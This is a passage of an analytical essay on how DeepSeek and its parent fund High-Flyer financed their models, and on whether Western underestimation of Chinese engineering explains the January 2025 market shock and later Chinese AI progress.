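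Li used the same method as Luk and got ten times as much, because 2025 was a very good year for High-Flyer. The result supports Luk's method but shows that the $70 million figure is a poor guide to a year with large gains. It doesn't help explain how High-Flyer paid for chips that SemiAnalysis had already counted in January 2025. For 2022 to 2024, when returns were flat or falling, Li's formula would give little more than the management fee.

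### DeepSeek's first outside investors

In April 2026 DIGITIMES Asia, citing *The Information*, reported that DeepSeek was considering outside funding for the first time and sought at least $300 million. It had previously turned down large technology companies and venture capital firms. DeepSeek closed the round in June. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that it raised around 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan.

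Fortune (2026) argued that DeepSeek hadn't really needed the money, because High-Flyer could pay for years of AI research. Huxiu's account is more convincing. Rivals were offering DeepSeek's leading researchers tens of millions of yuan, and it had no mature share scheme to keep them. High-Flyer's stockpiled GPUs were also no longer enough for V4. By August DeepSeek was in talks to raise at least another $7.4 billion, according to Channelchek's *DeepSeek's Founder Is Playing a Different Game With His Hedge Fund*. The article compares the June round with the 80 billion yuan that High-Flyer then managed. Luk had warned about this comparison, since most of that money was never High-Flyer's to spend.

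DeepSeek outgrew its parent in 2026, but it was much smaller in 2023 and may not have outgrown it by then. If DeepSeek first sold shares to outsiders in June 2026, no outsider had bought shares to pay for the earlier chips. This makes Luk's hypothetical outside money less likely. It also makes the large fleet less likely, unless High-Flyer's owners were richer than he assumed.

High-Flyer may have earned more than Luk estimated. Jiang reports that Liang was the largest investor in the funding round, with around 20 billion yuan (nearly $3 billion) "out of his own pocket". Luk's lifetime estimate and Li's estimate for 2025 add up to only about $1.1 billion, and Liang would not have received all of it. To make 20 billion yuan from the 2025 returns alone, he would have needed about 35 billion in the funds at the start of that year, more than three-quarters of everything High-Flyer managed.

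He may also have borrowed against his shares in DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng is world's richest creator of AI models* (2026) puts his fortune at $16.7 billion before the round and $36 billion after it, and most of that must be the value of DeepSeek. In 2023 he could not have borrowed on that scale against a new laboratory with no released models. But if much of the 20 billion yuan came from savings he built up in High-Flyer's funds before 2022, he could have bought far more chips than Luk thought possible.

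## Whether the shock came from Western underestimation

High-Flyer could afford a cluster big enough to train V3, so hidden chips aren't needed to explain the model. It is less obvious why a good model from a Chinese laboratory caused such a shock. One answer is that Western observers had underestimated Chinese technical ability. On this view, DeepSeek's achievement was explicable, and markets fell because investors had the wrong idea of China. An essay that Mauldin Economics (2025) published the day after the fall described DeepSeek's release in this way, as a challenge to the market's belief that China could not be creative under a repressive political regime.

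Western underestimation explains the shock only if Westerners misjudged Chinese engineers and share prices fell for that reason. Nine months earlier, Luk had argued that Westerners misjudged the Chinese economy as a whole, but no post in which he applied that argument to DeepSeek can be recovered.

### Luk's view of Chinese technology in 2024

In his April 2024 interview with Hsu, Luk argued that China's changing workforce was moving the economy from construction towards technology and advanced manufacturing. The largest cohort of Chinese workers was born around 1985, and at least 95% of them never went to college. They worked in the export factories of the 2000s and then, after the 2008 financial crisis, built housing and infrastructure. College enrolment had since risen steeply, and by 2024 the workforce was gaining 10 to 11 million graduates a year, including those from vocational schools.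 Luk gave the example of the electric car maker BYD, which was hiring graduates by the tens of thousands, many with higher degrees.

Luk thought old preconceptions kept Westerners from seeing the change. Many still expected China's inefficiencies to catch up with it eventually, as the Soviet Union's had. Another preconception was the "notion" that Chinese people "could only copy". He replied that copying is a way of learning, because engineers who take a product apart and rebuild it develop skills they can use in their own designs.

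Luk had seen Americans underestimate Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment. In 2005 and 2006, when he was investing in the industry, they were already worried about Huawei but assumed it was only copying code from its American rival Cisco and would never catch up. Luk said it was late to 3G, roughly level by 4G and ahead in 5G. Solar panels and electric vehicles followed the same course, and "we're constantly surprised by that," he said. He thought chips might be next.

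Luk had made the same mistake about China's high-speed railways. He was "pretty skeptical" when construction started, and for some years he shared the common view that they were a waste of money. The state railway company began publishing its accounts in 2013, but he took several years to notice. When he worked through them in Chinese, he found that the trains were reasonably full and that the company could carry its debts. Almost nobody with a passing interest in the subject would translate those accounts, so the wrong view survived even though the evidence against it was public.

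The number of graduates in a country is a weak predictor of whether it will produce a company like DeepSeek, which had about 150 employees, according to SemiAnalysis. A much smaller country could find that many good engineers. The quality of the best graduates matters more, and Hsu said more about this than Luk did. Hsu, a physics professor, told Luk that students from Chinese universities were among the best in American graduate programmes, and that research groups in China had largely caught up with American ones. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek hired only in China. A larger pool of graduates makes exceptional people easier to find, but a laboratory still has to attract them and use them well.

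### Falling costs and a Chinese laboratory

Some people who knew the technology well saw little reason for surprise. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic, described V3 as an expected point on a falling cost curve. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given standard was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay, so an equally good model should by then have cost a quarter to a third as much. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by enough to halve the expected cost again, so V3 could have cost an eighth as much as Sonnet without beating the trend.

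Amodei's arithmetic works, since DeepSeek's $5.6 million is an eighth of $45 million and he put the cost of Sonnet at a few tens of millions. But it depends on his own rating of a competitor's model. If Sonnet cost $30 million and V3 was just as good, the trend would predict a cost of $7.5 million to $10 million for V3. V3 would then be cheaper than expected, but not by enough to change the economics of the industry.

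The saving was expected, but Amodei wrote that a Chinese company had never before been the first to show it, and he called this geopolitically significant. His account therefore leaves some room for underestimation, because a person could know the cost trend and still assume that an American laboratory would achieve the saving first.

Amodei cared more about what the episode meant for export controls. He thought they now mattered more, though many people took V3 as proof that they had failed. When training gets cheaper, companies spend the same or more and get a better model, so every chip becomes more valuable. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips, costing tens of billions of dollars. He argued that a $100 billion smuggling trade couldn't be hidden the way a $1 billion one can. Good results from a laboratory with tens of thousands of chips did not show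 that China could get millions.

SemiAnalysis also thought such gains were routine. It calculated that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had fallen 1,200-fold, and wrote that the world noticed this time "because it was from a lab in China". Its best evidence was Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model that Google had released a month before R1. Gemini was cheaper than R1, could handle longer texts and did better on the few benchmarks that Google had published, yet it received none of the hype.

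Comparing R1 with Gemini, a similar product from an American company, is about the closest available thing to a controlled comparison, but the two differed in more than nationality. DeepSeek published R1's parameters for anyone to download, while Google did not release Gemini's. SemiAnalysis also blamed Google's weak marketing. Amodei suspected that R1 attracted attention largely because it showed users its reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 kept hidden. The business professor Ethan Mollick, whom TheZvi quotes, noted that many people had only used weak free models before trying DeepSeek's app. They were surprised by what any reasoning model could do in early 2025. They had underestimated AI, and would have been just as impressed by a free American model.

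### What investors got wrong

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was a well-informed American who clearly underestimated China. According to RADII's *Underdog Chinese AI DeepSeek Shakes Up the Tech World*, he put the American lead at "two to three years" in May 2024 and called that an eternity. By November, after DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 and Alibaba had released Qwen 2.5, he admitted he was shocked. "I thought the restrictions we placed on chips would keep them back," he said.

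Schmidt's mistake was different from the one Luk described. He had overrated American policy, and nothing in his explanation suggests he thought Chinese engineers could only copy. CSIS concluded that DeepSeek's success partly reflected failures in how the United States first applied its export controls, which is consistent with his explanation. Schmidt had also changed his mind two months before the market fell.

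For investors in Nvidia, the more important question was how many GPUs the industry would buy. An investor who thought highly of Chinese engineers could still have sold Nvidia's shares on 27 January, on the theory that cheaper training meant fewer chips. Nvidia disputed this theory in a statement printed in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*. The company called R1 a perfect example of test-time scaling, which means getting better answers by doing more computation each time someone uses the model, and added that running models requires "significant numbers" of its GPUs.

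Nvidia had an interest in saying so, but people with no stake in its share price agreed. On 26 January, dozens of Chinese AI researchers and investors met privately to discuss DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's translation of a summary of the meeting lists among their main conclusions, "Demand for compute remains strong and no company has enough." Nvidia's shares fell the next day as American investors acted on the belief that demand would weaken.

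DeepSeek may have had little to do with the fall. In *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee suggests that traders learned of Donald Trump's plan for tariffs on Taiwanese chips before he announced it later that Monday. Lee could not prove this, but he thought it explained why investors waited a week after R1's release to sell. He also noted that there was no second sell-off after the announcement.

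The price movements don't fit his theory very well. AMD, Nvidia's rival, also relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so a tariff should have hurt both companies. AMD fell by only 6%, about a third as much as Nvidia, while TSMC fell by 12%. Nvidia's shares also regained part of their loss on Tuesday, even though everyone knew about the tariffs by then. Lee's own article contains a simpler explanation for the delay. More than a million people downloaded DeepSeek's app over the weekend, and investors who had never read a technical report could try it on their phones.

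Nvidia's results since then support its side of the argument about demand. Kulp, Grzelewski and colleagues reported in *Can’t stop won’t stop* that demand was still strong in the first quarterly results after the fall. A year after R1, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) wrote in *DeepSought* that the episode had been more of a hiccup than a Sputnik moment. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. These sales show that anyone who sold because they expected cheap models to reduce the need for GPUs was badly wrong, though the sales don't prove that the share price was right before the fall. Those sellers were mistaken about the economics of computing, and they could have made the same mistake about an American laboratory.

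### Whether the oversight was only Western

Anyone who wanted to know about DeepSeek before the market fell could have found out. It had introduced multi-head latent attention, one of V3's main techniques, with its V2 model in May 2024. That month Lee named it as one of three Chinese AI companies to watch, and he recalls that specialists had been discussing it for more than a year before the fall. *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek’s Big Week*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI, describes China's progress in generative AI as happening "in plain sight". DeepSeek also wrote its technical reports in English, so Western readers couldn't blame a language barrier, as they could with the railway accounts.

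Nathan Lambert wrote in November 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, that most people who loosely followed AI had probably known of no Chinese laboratories at the start of that year. People who knew of none had no opinion of DeepSeek to correct. Ignorance isn't quite the same as underestimation, but the two are connected, because people who expect nothing original from China have little reason to look for it.

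Many people in China hadn't been paying attention either. ChinaTalk reports that the country's AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024. This may be a little too strong, because ChinaTalk's earlier profile credits the company with single-handedly starting a price war among Chinese AI developers, and those competitors must have noticed. Still, the summary of the January meeting published by Geopolitechs, whose participants worked in China's AI industry, calls DeepSeek a "mysterious Eastern force" and says that good information about it is scarce.

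Some Chinese people had also held the kind of low opinion that Luk found in the West. Jennifer Zhu Scott, in *DeepSeek’s success will undermine the US-China tech war*, writes that foreign degrees, especially American ones, still carry more prestige in China than domestic ones. Students and parents there were stunned to learn that DeepSeek's researchers had all studied in China. They knew far more about Chinese universities than a fund manager in New York did, yet they had underestimated them too, which Western prejudice can't explain. A simpler explanation is that Chinese universities had improved faster than their reputation, both in China and abroad.

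### DeepSeek's rivals and V4

Whether anyone had underestimated China also depends on how typical DeepSeek was. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, thought it had three advantages that few other laboratories anywhere shared, including its origins in a quantitative fund and the lack of a business model for its AI models. He warned against both underestimating its success and reading too much into it. If DeepSeek was an exception, people who failed to predict it may still have been right about Chinese AI in general.

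There was some evidence against this in January 2025. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* points out that around the same time, three other Chinese laboratories announced models that they said could match o1. CSIS suspected that the government had coordinated the announcements. That might explain their timing, but not how the laboratories were able to build three competitive models.

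The evidence since then is much stronger. According to Lambert, by November 2025 many Chinese companies had come close to the best open models in only six months, and some had started work on foundation models only after DeepSeek's success. This fits Luk's account of a broad supply of skilled people better than Xu's account of one unusual company. However, the newcomers could study DeepSeek's papers and download its models, so DeepSeek may have made their progress much easier.

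Amodei and SemiAnalysis had expected catching up to become harder. Reasoning models were new in January 2025, and a small amount of reinforcement learning improved them greatly, so several companies could build good ones cheaply. Amodei predicted that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone spent more. Yet in the autumn of 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored about the same as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on its benchmarks. Willison notes that it cost half as much to use as Opus 5.5, and that Moonshot promised to publish the parameters by 4 November.

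Chinese laboratories were also trying new designs at the same time as American ones. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which passes text through the same group of layers several times, adding processing steps without adding parameters. Willison had seen the idea only days before, in a model that the American company Thinking Machines released on 20 November. Z.ai can hardly have copied it from that release in so little time.

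DeepSeek released the parameters of V4 Pro in April 2026, followed in the summer by a smaller model, V4 Flash 0731. Willison lists V4 Flash at 304 billion parameters, with a price of $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it above MiniMax M3, another Chinese model with 428 billion parameters. Willison thought V4 Flash might offer the best value of any model available. DeepSeek released an updated V4 Pro in August, at first only as an online service.

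The best Chinese open models are still some months behind the leading American ones, which now include Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In January 2025, Amodei estimated that V3 was seven to ten months behind, so the gap has not widened much, if at all, in almost two years of export controls. Schmidt's estimate of two to three years was too high when he made it and still is.
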